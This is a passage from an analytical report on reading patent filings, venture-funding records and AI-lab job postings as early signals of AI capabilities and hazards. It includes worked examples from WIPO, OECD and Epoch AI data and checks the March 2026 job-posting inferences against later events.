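A patent's current owner may not be the company that had the idea. HP bought the patents, software and team of Humane, a start-up that made a wearable AI assistant, for $116 million in February 2025, according to Sacra's *Why Meta bought Limitless*. In a database sorted by current owner, Humane's inventions could now look like years of work by HP. Comparing the original applicant with the current owner usually reveals such purchases, which patent offices often record as assignments. The purchase is also a signal about HP, but one that dates from February 2025 rather than from the priority date of Humane's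 patents.

It makes sense to read the independent claims first, because they show what the applicant most wants to control, and then the description, for likely users and settings. The description needs to be read with more caution. Karizat and colleagues note that the format rewards broad descriptions, since applicants do not want to rule out a profitable use, and that US law does not require evidence that the invention works or any discussion of harm.

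Filing in several countries costs more, so it suggests that the applicant sees commercial value in the invention. *Patent Trends Update in GenAI* (2026), from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, found that only about 9% of the generative-AI patent families published in 2025 had publications in two or more jurisdictions. This is partly because Chinese applicants, who produce most of the families, file mainly at home, and partly because many families are too recent to have publications abroad. A foreign filing is therefore weak evidence that the applicant sees commercial value, but the lack of one in a recent family means very little.

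### What the totals show, and how late

WIPO counted 18,862 generative-AI patent families published in 2024 and 37,808 in 2025. It dates each family by its first publication, so the doubling mostly reflects applications filed from about mid-2022 to mid-2024 rather than a surge in invention in 2025.

The delay is clearest in the counts for different kinds of model. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) are an older method in which one network produces images and another classifies images as real or generated. Diffusion models, which produce images by removing noise step by step, came later.

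| Families published | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 881 | about 14,100 |
| Generative adversarial networks | 2,370 | 5,245 |
| Diffusion models | 441 | nearly 4,000 |

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In 2023, published patent families on generative adversarial networks still outnumbered those on language models by almost three to one. Because of the 18-month delay between filing and publication, the families published that year came mostly from applications filed between mid-2021 and mid-2022, before ChatGPT existed. At the end of 2023, these counts were therefore a worse guide to where AI was going than ordinary newspaper coverage.

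Changes in vocabulary also distort the totals. Language models are autoregressive, meaning they produce each piece of text from the pieces before it. Yet patent families labelled "autoregressive" grew only from 126 in 2023 to 557 in 2025, and WIPO suspects that applicants now write "large language model" instead.

Patent filings in the speech, voice and music category fell in 2024, even though companies were busy developing voice products. WIPO suggests this may be because many voice systems now run on general models and are classified under text or another category. Anyone using the speech category to track work on inferring emotion from voices could have wrongly concluded that interest was fading.

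### How one company can look like a national surge

Japan's output rose from 398 generative-AI patent families in 2023 to 3,835 in 2025, the fastest growth of any leading country. Most of the 2025 families came from SoftBank, a telecommunications and investment group. WIPO credits it with 2,985 families, more than any other organisation, nearly all filed in 2023 and published in 2025. Without them, Japan would have had roughly 860 families in 2025, about twice the 2023 figure instead of nearly ten times.

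SoftBank also affects the world total. If its families are left out, growth from 2024 to 2025 falls from 100% to about 85%.

SoftBank's applications were published in 2025, so they were probably filed in the second half of 2023, at about 16 a day, including weekends. WIPO connects them with SoftBank's turn towards AI, and the company has invested heavily in data centres and in OpenAI. Even so, 16 a day looks more like a campaign to file patents than the steady output of a research laboratory. An analyst who sees a sudden national or global rise in filings should recalculate it without the largest applicant, then read a random sample of that applicant's filings.

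### Two attempts to read patents for harm

Karizat and colleagues examined what problems inventors say emotion AI will solve in mental health, and for whom. One researcher read all 58 patent applications and extracted the passages on uses and problems. Two researchers developed a shared set of theme labels using 20 of the extracts, and one of them labelled the rest. The team then used the results to reason about what could go wrong if the inventions worked as described and people adopted them, a method known as ethical speculation.

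Inventors often described patients as unable to report their own feelings reliably. One application described a "lack of accuracy and reliability" in diagnosis based on patients' reports, and others proposed using objective measurement instead of patients' memories. Inventors also said their systems would improve care, help people regulate their emotions and prevent harm that they attributed to mental illness. Karizat and colleagues argue that this vision links mental illness with crime, treats patients as unable to make their own decisions and leads to intensive surveillance.

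The study is convincing about what inventors had in mind. It does not show that patents give early warning, and Karizat and colleagues say they do not mean to predict the future of emotion AI. Testing whether patents give such warning would require finding out how many of the 58 systems reached patients, when, and whether the expected harms followed.

According to Nature Asia's summary, *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology* (2025), by Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, covers more than 19,000 papers presented at a leading computer-vision conference between 1990 and 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cite them. The number of papers that contributed to surveillance-related patents grew fivefold from the 1990s to the 2010s. The United States and China produced by far the most of these papers. In a random sample of 100 papers and patents, 90% of the papers and 86% of the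 patents involved extracting data about humans.

The fivefold rise partly reflects the conference's growth. The sample figures are more striking, though "data about humans" is a broad category that includes homes, streets and offices as well as faces and bodies. It would presumably include a system that stops a car from hitting pedestrians, which few people would call surveillance.

Kalluri and colleagues also noticed that papers often used vague language, such as calling people "objects", which could hide the surveillance potential of the work. This is a good reason to read patents alongside papers, because a company that patents a use of a tracking method has to explain that use, even if researchers presented the method as an abstract problem.

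However, the study is limited as evidence of early warning, because a patent can cite only papers that already exist, so the papers were bound to come first. The study also looked back from patents to the papers they cite, and did not test how often a worrying patent led to a deployed surveillance system. Like Karizat and colleagues, Kalluri and colleagues mainly show what people intended to do with a technology, on a scale that makes it hard to dismiss those intentions as the ideas of a few eccentric inventors.

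### Many patented ideas are never built

Meta applied in 2023 for a patent on a system that would imitate a dead user's posts and messages. When the patent attracted attention, Meta said it had "no plans to move forward with this example", as 404 Media's *Meta's AI Patent to Simulate Dead People* reports. A spokesperson was less definite about the emotion application, saying only that Meta might not develop the product even if it received the patent.

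Large companies file many patent applications that they have no firm plan to use. They may want to block a rival, protect themselves in a lawsuit or keep an option open. An application is therefore not a reliable sign that a product is coming, though it may still justify adjusting an estimate.

A single patent application can be evidence of a coming launch without making that launch likely. Suppose that 60% of the companies that will launch an emotion-inferring wearable within three years first file an application like Meta's, and that 20% of similar companies that will not launch one also do. The likelihood ratio is then three, so an analyst who had put the chance of a launch at 5% should raise it to about 14%. These percentages are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones for AI.

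A company's denial should be weighed the same way. Meta could truthfully say that it "might not" build something whether it had 200 people working on it or none, so the statement should hardly change the estimate. Saying that it has "no plans" to build it is slightly stronger evidence, though plans can change.

A company other than the applicant may build the product. In 2020 Amazon added a feature called Tone to its Halo wearable, which used pitch and pace to assess how the wearer sounded to others. Amazon closed the Halo line in 2023. Because consumers could buy a product that inferred emotion from voice years before Meta's application, the application adds little to the probability that such a capability will exist. It is more informative about who might offer the capability next, and about combining voice with eye movements, location and phone use.

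404 Media's *Meta Patents AI Glasses to Use Facial Recognition to Identify People* describes another Meta application, for glasses that would recognise the people in view and edit clips of them into a highlight reel. Two applications for wearables that observe people all day are somewhat better evidence of Meta's direction than one, though both may come from a legal department that habitually files everything.

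### The frontier developers that file very little

*AI Patents Break 100,000 Grants Milestone* (2026), by the patent data vendor IFI CLAIMS, reports that Google had 671 AI patent applications in the United States in 2025 and Microsoft had 585. OpenAI had 27, Anthropic had seven, and xAI and DeepSeek had none.

IFI CLAIMS describes these as applications "filed" in 2025, but many applications from that year were still unpublished when it released the figures in July 2026. Either the counts are incomplete or they refer to applications published in 2025, most of which would have priority dates from mid-2023 to mid-2024. Either way, they are a poor guide to what OpenAI was inventing in late 2025. But the gap between 671 and seven is much too large for the publication delay to explain.

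The more likely explanation is that some developers prefer trade secrets. A patent expires and requires its owner to describe the invention publicly, while a trade secret lasts as long as the company can keep it. Secrecy suits training methods particularly well because companies can seldom tell from a rival's finished model how it was trained, which makes a patent on a training method hard to enforce and therefore worth little. WIPO found that OpenAI held 35 filings worldwide in late 2025, covering product features such as code generation, image generation and text editing rather than the basic design of its models. WIPO infers from this that OpenAI relies mainly on secrecy and speed.

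Patent counts are skewed towards older and larger companies, and an analyst cannot be reassured by a search that finds nothing. A company that files seven applications a year probably would not have patented a dangerous new training method even if it had one.

### Which hazards patents can reveal

Patents are most useful for hazards that come from a visible product feature, especially one that needs new hardware and takes years to reach the market. Emotion inference is a good example. A company that sells such a feature cannot hide it from competitors for long, so it has good reason to patent it.

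A patent application that describes a capability does not necessarily show who will use it on whom. Meta's application concerns a personal device, so it is weak evidence that an employer will score its staff's moods. An application that described call-centre workers and their supervisors would be much stronger evidence. The setting also affects whether the use is legal in the EU, which has banned AI that infers emotions in workplaces and schools since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban does not cover consumer products.

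Camera surveillance is another good candidate, since the patents that Kalluri and colleagues examined often concerned people and the places they use. Patents can also draw attention to organisations that few AI analysts follow. State Grid Corporation of China, an electricity company, has 1,144 generative-AI patent families, 853 of them published in 2024 and 2025. WIPO links them to running the grid, planning infrastructure and predicting when equipment will need maintenance. Someone worried about AI failures in power networks could use the filings to learn which tasks the company may hand over to AI, well before an accident happens.

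Patents give at best a partial view of military targeting aids. Dual-use components, such as cameras that recognise vehicles, may appear in ordinary patent applications, but secrecy orders can keep the most important inventions from being published.

Patent filings are least suited to tracking AI that automates AI research. IFI CLAIMS found that US applications on AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, rose 40% in 2025, with Nvidia, Microsoft and Google filing the most. Part of that rise may reflect another change in vocabulary, as "agent" became fashionable. At the current pace of progress, a developer that uses agents to improve its own models also has little reason to care about a patent it might receive several years later.

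## Following venture and corporate investment

A developer that files almost no patents still has to pay for chips and staff. Anthropic, for example, closed a $65 billion funding round on 28 May 2026, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu (2026). Funding records show the largest developers quickly. They could also give early warning of start-ups, which often raise money before they have a product, but in practice new companies appear in the records late, if at all.

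### From negotiation to database

In the United States, a company that sells shares privately often has to file a short notice called Form D with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The notice is due within 15 days after the first sale. The SEC's *Filing a Form D Notice* (2024) defines the date of that sale as the date the first investor is irrevocably committed by contract. The form lists the company, its executives and directors, a broad industry and the amount sold, but it does not describe the product.

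| Stage | What an outsider can see | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | Nothing, apart from leaks | Often weeks or months before closing |
| Closing | Usually nothing | Day 0 |
| Form D, where required | Company, people, amount | Up to 15 days after the first binding commitment |
| Announcement | Amount, lead investor, a flattering description | From the same day to never |
| Database entry | The same, with industry labels | Days for an announced round; possibly years for a quiet one |
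| Correction | Rounds that the database missed | Mostly in the following year |

Companies often file a Form D before raising any money, to be sure of meeting the deadline, and enter zero for the amount sold and the number of investors, as National Law Review explains. An analyst who records such a form as a completed round may be recording one that never happens. A missing form is weak evidence that a company raised no money, because some private sales don't require one and some companies break the rule. BCLP's *SEC enforcement actions for failure to file Form D* notes that a company that fails to file a required form commits a violation but keeps its exemption from registering the shares.

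Later corrections to deal counts are large enough to reverse a trend. Hathaway (2019), in *Lagged Deals and the Dynamic Nature of Venture Capital Databases*, compared successive yearbooks from the data company PitchBook. A year after first publication, the count of angel and seed rounds (the earliest kinds) had risen by 15–18%, early venture rounds by 14% and later ones by about 11%. These figures come from a handful of yearbooks published while PitchBook was still getting better at finding deals, so today's corrections may well differ in size.

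Investment databases often miss a company's early rounds until it raises money again, either because nobody announced them or because the investors put off setting a share price. A company that fails before its second round may never be added, so the early rounds added later are those of survivors. As a result, a first round in 2018 will look like a better predictor of success in today's data than it would have to an analyst in 2018.

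### What counts as an AI company

The OECD starts with industry labels from Preqin, a financial data company. It then searches company descriptions for general terms such as "machine learning", techniques such as "reinforcement learning" and applications such as "computer vision", according to the OECD's methodological note, *Preqin data*.

CSET's *Country Activity Tracker (CAT)* uses a broader rule. It counts a company that meets any of three criteria: its Crunchbase description contains AI keywords, Crunchbase tags it as AI, or it has at least one AI paper or patent in PARAT, a company tracker that has since closed. *Country AI Activity Metrics*, the newer documentation for the same data, mentions only two criteria. Such a rule change can alter a total even if investors do nothing differently.

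A start-up might sell employers a "wellbeing platform" that infers mood from typing, without mentioning AI in its description. The OECD would miss this company unless Preqin had labelled it as an AI company, while the three-part Georgetown rule would include it if it held one AI patent. But the Georgetown rule would also include a furniture maker with one AI patent, and would count all the money it raised for furniture. For a hazard scan, the broader Georgetown rule is the better starting point, provided someone then checks the companies by hand.

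The two organisations also count different kinds of deals. The OECD leaves out mergers and sales of existing shares because that money goes to other investors rather than to the start-up. CSET includes mergers and acquisitions. It dates each deal by its announcement and fills in undisclosed amounts with the median for similar deals. These estimates are reasonable for a national total, but an analyst following one company needs to distinguish them from reported figures.

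Neither series covers what a listed company spends on its own AI, which appears in its accounts, or what a parent company gives an AI developer it owns. The omission is large. OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* includes an experimental estimate that AI-related investment within the EU alone could have reached €294 billion in 2023, about 2.4 times the venture capital that went to AI companies worldwide.

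Industry labels are a poor guide to a product's intended use. The OECD groups 228 Preqin labels into 20 industries, and companion chatbots could fall under consumer services, media or healthcare. An analyst has to read each description and record what the product does, who operates it and whom it is used on.

Even "generative AI" is an unreliable label. The OECD counts only $35.3 billion of venture capital for generative-AI companies in 2025, yet the year's five largest AI deals totaled nearly $63 billion. It places Anthropic, Mistral and xAI under "IT infrastructure and hosting", which received $109.3 billion. The generative-AI figure depends on keywords in company descriptions, and Anthropic calls itself an AI safety and research company. The figure therefore probably omits some of the most important developers.

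### Why the total is not enough

Here is an invented category, software that infers emotions at work, in which every round except one is worth $5 million:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies raising their first round | 12 | 7 |
| All rounds | 20 | 15 |
| Largest round | $5m | $130m |
| Median round | $5m | $5m |
| Mean round | $5m | $13.3m |
| Total | $100m | $200m |
| Total without the largest round | $95m | $70m |

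The total has doubled, but fewer companies are entering and the typical round is no bigger. Late reporting doesn't explain the fall in new entrants, since adding 18% to the seven first rounds gives only about eight. The $130 million round is evidence about one company rather than the whole category, but it still matters because one well-funded supplier could sell to hundreds of employers. The danger to workers could therefore grow while the number of suppliers shrinks.

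In the third quarter of 2026, the number of cybersecurity seed deals similarly fell for the second quarter in a row while the wider US venture market was strong, according to *AI security took more than one in three cybersecurity seed funding deals* (Zorz, 2026). The share in the title is also interesting, because investors who back protection for AI systems presumably expect customers to worry about attacks on those systems.

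Analysts should also compare median round sizes at the same stage, because a category's overall median will rise if it has more mature companies than it did last year. In the first quarter of 2026, the median US Series A round (usually the first large one after seed funding) was $19.6 million and the median Series C was $75 million, according to GamesBeat's *Q1 2026 hit big VC records* (2026).

### The totals through 2025 and into 2026

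The OECD puts venture investment in AI companies at $8.3 billion in 2012 and $258.7 billion in 2025. Deals over $100 million made up about 73% of the 2025 value, and deals over $1 billion made up almost half. The mean deal was $35.8 million and the median was $5 million.

According to the OECD's best-known figure, AI took 61% of all venture capital in 2025, up from 30% in 2022. AI companies had raised almost the same amount in 2021 as in 2025, $257.3 billion, but their total halved by 2023 before recovering. AI's share was higher in 2025 than in 2021 because venture investment in everything else fell from more than $540 billion to about $168 billion. These figures are not adjusted for inflation, and in real terms AI investment was lower in 2025 than in 2021.

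The growth in 2026 is much harder to explain away. Dominguez (2026), in *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%*, reports that AI took 82.7% of the $515.8 billion invested in US start-ups in the first nine months. That is about $427 billion, or roughly twice the US total for AI in the whole of 2025, which works out at $209 billion from the figures of NVCA (2026), the American venture capital association. (The $698 billion is less exact than it looks, since Huxiu cites a Crunchbase total of $679 billion for the same period.)

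A few companies account for most of the investment. In the first quarter of 2026, five companies received $195.6 billion, according to PitchBook and NVCA's *PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026). Huxiu lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Databricks and the robotaxi company Waymo. By comparison, the 4,154 American start-ups that received their first venture financing in the first nine months of 2025 raised a total of $16.6 billion, according to PitchBook's *2026 US Venture Capital Outlook*.

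The true fall in the number of deals may be smaller than 23%. If the count for 2025 has grown by 15% since PitchBook or a rival first published it, and the count for 2026 grows by the same amount, the fall would be about 11%. The investment totals are good evidence that a handful of developers can afford far more computing power than before, but almost no evidence of what anyone will do with it.

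### From funding to harm: companion chatbots

An early funding round can reveal little about the risks of a company's later products. The start-up Luka joined the investment programme Y Combinator in early 2015 with an app that recommended restaurants by chat. In 2017 it released Replika, a companion chatbot that people use as a friend or romantic partner. In February 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. Luka's early funding came about eight years before the order, when its product was still a restaurant app.

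Character.AI's funding was more informative but came later. The company opened its chatbots to the public in September 2022 and announced a $150 million funding round in March 2023. In February 2024, a 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide after months of conversations with one of the company's chatbots. His mother sued the company that October, alleging that the chatbot had contributed to his death.

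An analyst who noticed the funding announcement at once would have seen it about six months after deployment and 11 months before the boy's death. Products are often already in use by the time a large round appears, because seed money usually pays for a prototype and the OECD describes Series A as money for winning customers and expanding after the idea has been shown to work. A large round can still give warning of harm that grows with the number of users.

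The announcement showed that investors expected Character.AI to attract a large audience. That would have justified a closer look at the company but not a confident prediction, because the announcement did not show how many users were children or how the chatbot responded when one of them mentioned suicide.

A search for companion start-ups would also have missed companies that added companions to an existing product. xAI added animated companions to its Grok chatbot in July 2025 without a funding round for them. Luka and Character.AI stand out only in hindsight, so they can't be used to estimate how often such a search would raise false alarms.

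### When a supplier funds its own customer

Much of the money now comes from suppliers to AI developers. Nvidia bought more than $40 billion of shares in AI companies in the first four months of 2026, according to Huxiu. Cloud providers tie their investments to long contracts for their own services. Huxiu reports that corporate investors account for 87.9% of US venture investment in AI by value, though such figures usually count the full value of any round a corporate investor joined.

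In a circular deal, a supplier invests in a customer, which spends the money on the supplier's products. In September 2025, for example, Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in stages as OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. The $100 billion did not belong in any total of money raised, because a letter of intent is not a closed round.

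Circular deals inflate the signal because one decision produces several records. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends $8 billion of it on the chip maker's products. The deal shows up as a funding round, a jump in chip sales and a large order for a data centre. An analyst might start with a 5% chance that a new capability will arrive within a year and give each record a likelihood ratio of two. Treating the records as independent, the analyst would multiply the ratios to get eight and raise the estimate to about 30%. If all three records follow from the same agreement, the combined ratio is closer to two and the estimate should be under 10%.

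The investor's motive matters too. A pension fund that buys shares in a developer must expect them to be worth something. A chip maker gets part of its money back as sales, so it may invest even if it has doubts about the developer. This circular funding is poor evidence of independent confidence or customer demand, but it is fairly good evidence that the developer will have more computing power, because part of the money buys chips.

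On 26 November 2026, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that this structure makes stress in one area more likely to spread to another. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank expects the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings.

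The Bank is worried about the financial system, but the same connections also matter to someone scanning for AI risk. If one lender or supplier got into trouble, funding could fall at many developers together, which would not show that the technology had stopped improving.

### Companies that exaggerate their AI

Start-ups have a strong reason to call themselves AI companies. In 2019 the London investment firm MMC Ventures found that start-ups with the AI label attracted 15–50% more funding. It also reviewed 2,830 European start-ups that others had classed as AI companies, and in about 40% of them it found no evidence that AI was important to the product. Outside websites had mislabelled some of these companies, so not all of them had exaggerated. The figures predate ChatGPT, but the incentive to use the label has hardly weakened since.

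Overstating the use of AI has sometimes led to fraud charges. In April 2025 American prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with fraud. According to prosecutors, he raised more than $42 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases. They said workers in the Philippines and elsewhere did it by hand, and the automation rate was effectively zero.

An analyst who believed Nate's announcements would have raised a false alarm about the capability. But a product can do harm without working as advertised. Software sold as a way to read workers' moods could get someone dismissed even if its output is noise, and customers who believe they are dealing with a machine may be showing their private details to strangers. Before treating a funding round as evidence of a capability, it helps to look for a working demonstration, a technical team or a customer who has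 measured the results.

### Whether funding predicts capability or harm

The main investment series, the OECD's brief and CSET's tracker, measure how much money goes to AI companies, but neither tests whether investment predicts a later capability or harm. The OECD cautions that past trends in investment markets are not always a guide to the future. It proposes studying the criteria investors use, especially whether they consider trustworthiness. That would explain investors' choices but would not show whether their investments gave any warning of AI risk.

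A proper test would start with a copy of a database saved in, say, January 2020, before later corrections added early funding rounds for companies that survived. Researchers would list every company in one hazard category, including those that later failed or changed their product, and record which had deployed a system and which had caused documented harm by a fixed date. They would also need a comparison group of similar companies without funding, because a high rate of deployment among the funded companies might only mean that most companies in that category deploy something.

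## Analysing job postings

An employer can leave a product's name and launch date out of a job advertisement, but it has to name the skills it wants or the wrong people will apply. In July 2026, an Anthropic spokesperson said the titles of its openings for explosives and nuclear weapons specialists name the exact harm because the company needs that precision to recruit the right candidates (Axios, *Help wanted*, 2026). Job postings are also public immediately, unlike patent applications. However, a posting describes a vacancy, so an analyst has to infer what the team is building.

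### From careers page to dataset

The work starts with saving dated copies of each careers page, ideally every week, because companies take postings down when they fill or cancel them. Some pages run on recruitment software with a data feed that anyone can read without a password, such as Greenhouse, which hosts the openings of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Greenhouse's record for each post gives the dates when the company first published it and last changed it. Anthropic's *Senior Safeguards Policy Lead, Cyber Harms* (2026), for example, went up on 20 August 2026 and changed a day later. If a company keeps editing a post, the two dates could be months apart.

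Job postings can also contain duplicates. One job board dates Anthropic's *Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High Yield Explosives* (2026) to 13 January 2026. Two other boards list the same Anthropic title with the dates 1 April and 28 April, and the cities differ too. These could be three vacancies, one vacancy that Anthropic posted three times, or one that the boards listed late. Greenhouse's feed can often settle the question because it numbers posts and jobs separately, so two posts with the same job number are for the same job. General invitations to apply have no job number, and an analyst should count them separately.

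The way roles are sorted into categories can affect the results considerably. *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, an independent count that used Claude to read the careers pages, put about 40% of openings at both Anthropic and OpenAI under sales and marketing. Epoch AI's figures for March 2026 are closer to 30%. The independent count also listed no chip or hardware roles at OpenAI, where Epoch AI found 21 for chips alone. Some of the gap may be real, since the two counts have different dates. But the independent count mentions OpenAI's camera engineers in its predictions, so at least some hardware jobs must have been put in another category. An analyst who changes a category also needs to re-sort older copies of the postings.

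Software can handle the ordinary postings, but a person should read the unusual ones in full, after removing the text that all of a company's postings share. Greenhouse joins a company-wide introduction and conclusion to every description. The application form under Anthropic's chemical-weapons posting also asks about service in the US military and states that the company is a federal contractor or subcontractor, because the law makes contractors collect those answers. If Anthropic uses the same form elsewhere, a search of whole pages for "military" will turn up accountants. (Kalyani and colleagues cut the start and end of their 51 million postings for a similar reason.)

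The last step is to compare each category's share of openings over time, because a growing company advertises more jobs of nearly every kind. Shares can also mislead, so analysts need the counts as well. If a company keeps 60 research openings while its total grows from 300 to 600, research falls from 20% to 10% of openings without being cut. Snapshots also over-represent jobs that are hard to fill, because a role that stays open for six months appears in six monthly snapshots, while one filled in a month appears in one.

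### Four Western developers in March 2026

Denain and Hutcheson compared job openings at Anthropic and OpenAI in March 2026 with those a year earlier. The biggest change was in "go-to-market" roles, which cover selling a product and getting customers to use it.

| Share of openings | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Go-to-market, a year earlier | 17% | 18% |
| Go-to-market, March 2026 | 31% | 28% |
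| Technical help for customers, a year earlier | 5% | 11% |
| Technical help for customers, March 2026 | 11% | 17% |
| Research, March 2026 | 12% | 7% |

Denain and Hutcheson infer from the technical roles that customers were struggling to make full use of the products. They may be right, but a company that was simply winning a lot of large customers would advertise the same jobs.

OpenAI listed 21 chip roles, 3% of its openings, and 15 roles for the consumer device. Anthropic had no chip roles, but it was seeking engineers to oversee data centres that outside firms design and build, and three lawyers to negotiate the contracts. xAI had 27 openings for people who produce or label training data. The other three developers had no dedicated roles for this work, and Denain and Hutcheson suggest they outsource it or keep the hiring less visible. An analyst who counted only postings would conclude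 that, of the four, only xAI relied on human labellers.

### Six Chinese companies in June 2026

Epoch AI also analysed job postings in China. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) covered DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba. ByteDance was looking for an engineer to speed up its language models with CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, which is strong evidence that it still runs models on Nvidia chips. ByteDance also showed interest in other hardware, giving priority in another posting to applicants who knew Ascend and Cambricon, two Chinese lines of chips.

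Z.ai boasted in a job posting that it had trained an image model, GLM-Image, entirely on Chinese chips. That shows the company has used the chips and isn't only interested in them, but the model has just 16 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues think the largest Chinese models are probably 10 to 100 times bigger. Their best guess is that Chinese developers often use domestic chips to run models but rarely for the main training of large ones.

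The postings also showed start-ups moving from rented computers towards their own data centres. MiniMax wanted people to help build them, Moonshot wanted someone to procure them, and DeepSeek advertised a data-centre job in Inner Mongolia. A place name like that gives analysts somewhere to look for construction. Wu and colleagues found no information on whether these companies rent computing power abroad, a known loophole in American export controls.

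The appendix may be the most useful part for someone worried about companion chatbots. Five of the six companies, all except Moonshot, had openings for role-play or companion products. Funding records would not have shown the ones at ByteDance and Alibaba, just as they did not show xAI's companions.

### How the March inferences turned out

By early December 2026, enough information was public to check the March study's main inferences about hardware at OpenAI and Anthropic. Each lead time in the table runs from 24 March, when Epoch AI published the study, to the first public confirmation.

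| Inference | By December 2026 | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's device is portable and runs on a battery | Confirmed by press reports, not by OpenAI | At most 16 weeks |
| The device has a camera | Confirmed by press reports, not by OpenAI | None; the press was a month ahead |
| The device has its own AI chip and runs models itself | Still open | |
| OpenAI is designing its own chips | Confirmed | 10 to 14 weeks |
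| OpenAI is building robots | Confirmed as a programme; no product yet | About 10 weeks |
| Anthropic has no chip effort | Contradicted within months | |

OpenAI had already said in January that it was "on track" to unveil a device in the second half of the year, according to Axios' *OpenAI aims to debut first device in 2026* (2026). On 20 February, MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026) had relayed The Information's report of a camera. The postings added the battery and the portability. On 14 July Bloomberg reported a movable speaker without a screen, according to Horne's *OpenAI's first hardware device sounds half-speaker, half-robot* (2026), and MacRumors' *OpenAI's First Devices* (2026) mentions a rechargeable battery. By August there were reports of a doughnut shape and a price of $300 to $400, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Aims to Redefine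 Smart Speakers With First AI Device* (2026). OpenAI had apparently not unveiled the device by early December. If it ships in early 2027, as reported, the March study will have given a respectable lead time of at least nine months. An analyst who read only the technology press would have had ten months, with less detail.

The chip inference was correct but not very informative, because the project was no secret. OpenAI unveiled Jalapeño, a chip for running models, in June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic confirmed it is designing custom chips for Claude*. On 10 April, The Next Web (2026) had described Broadcom as "already" OpenAI's design partner.

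Robotics is the best example of job postings as an early signal, though the credit belongs to earlier readers of those postings. On 24 September 2025, *OpenAI Appears to Be Entering Its Robotics Era* (Urwin, 2025) drew attention to the hiring. The Decoder's *OpenAI is quietly rebuilding its robotics team* reports that the listings mentioned "general-purpose robots" and training by remote control and simulation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the robotics team's recruitment drive at the end of May 2026, eight months after Urwin's article. The early coverage leaned towards humanoid robots, but it is still unclear whether OpenAI will build them. OpenAI's *Firmware Lead, Robotics* describes plans for robots that help skilled workers build infrastructure first, and for a personal robot for everyone in the long term, either of which could be pursued without a humanoid design.

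Job postings gave no early warning of Anthropic's chip project. Denain and Hutcheson's reading of the postings was probably right in March, because Anthropic still had no dedicated chip team in April, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Eyes Custom AI Chip Design as Claude's Demand Hits New Highs*. But only 17 days after their study came out, Reuters reported that the company was exploring chips. By early July it was doing early design work, according to Liu's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip*. Anthropic confirmed the project later in the summer, when it was advertising for engineers who had "shipped silicon". Those postings came months after the first press reports. A lack of postings in a category is evidence about what a company is doing now, but it is a poor reason to feel reassured about the next six months.

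These results are too few to give a hit rate, which would also require scoring the study's inferences about Google DeepMind's glasses and humanoid robot, and about OpenAI's social products and jobs platform. Denain and Hutcheson presumably also read the news, so nobody can tell how much they learned from the postings alone. A cleaner test would give the postings to someone who had not followed the companies and ask for dated predictions with probabilities.

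### What a safety opening can mean

A company may advertise a safety role because it has found a hazard, because it expects one, because a law requires the post, or because the last person left.

In late December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness at $555,000 a year, as Rogelberg (2025) reported in Fortune. The hire would run the framework that OpenAI uses to track capabilities that could create severe new risks, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). Altman's announcement gave two of the possible reasons for such a hire. He wrote that models were already uncovering critical security vulnerabilities, a hazard OpenAI had already found, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Sam Altman Calls for a Head of Preparedness at OpenAI*. *OpenAI is looking for a new Head of Preparedness* also quotes him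 as wanting help to "gain confidence in the safety of running systems that can self-improve", which sounds like a hazard OpenAI expects.

The announcement was a much better signal than the vacancy, because the job title alone didn't show which risk to prepare for. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing had found thousands of software vulnerabilities, some of them decades old, according to Outlook Business. Someone who took Altman's remark seriously in December would have had perhaps three months to prepare for AI that finds such flaws in bulk.

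Anthropic's search for a chemical-weapons specialist shows how a job posting for safety work can cause a false alarm. The BBC and others reported on the search in March 2026, including Semafor in *Anthropic hires explosives expert to prevent misuse* (2026) on 17 March. If the job board's date is right, the posting had been public for nine weeks by then. The OECD's incident monitor classed the recruitment as an "AI Hazard" in an AI-generated entry, *Anthropic and OpenAI Hire Weapons Experts to Prevent AI Misuse* (2026), which also states that no direct harm had occurred. But Anthropic told the BBC that the role resembled others it had already created, according to MyJoyOnline, which republished the BBC's story.

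The duties in the posting are more informative than the title. Anthropic wanted someone to review traffic for possible violations and respond rapidly to "escalations involving dangerous C/E queries" (chemicals and explosives). This suggests that people were already sending such queries, or that Anthropic expected them to. It does not show that Claude could give a would-be attacker useful help, since a careful developer would fill this job either way. If 90% of developers whose model could really help with a chemical weapon advertise such a role, and 70% of the others do too, the likelihood ratio is about 1.3. An analyst who had put the chance that the model could help at 10% should then raise it to 12.5%. These percentages are invented, but the real ratio is unlikely to be large.

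By July Anthropic had 32 openings for people to prevent misuse in areas from nuclear weapons to financial scams. Politis' *Anthropic Hires 32 Experts to Stop Its Own AI From Causing Catastrophe* reported these openings as hires. A jump from a few such openings to 32 would be more interesting than any single opening, but analysts would need to compare it with the company's total openings, which were also growing.

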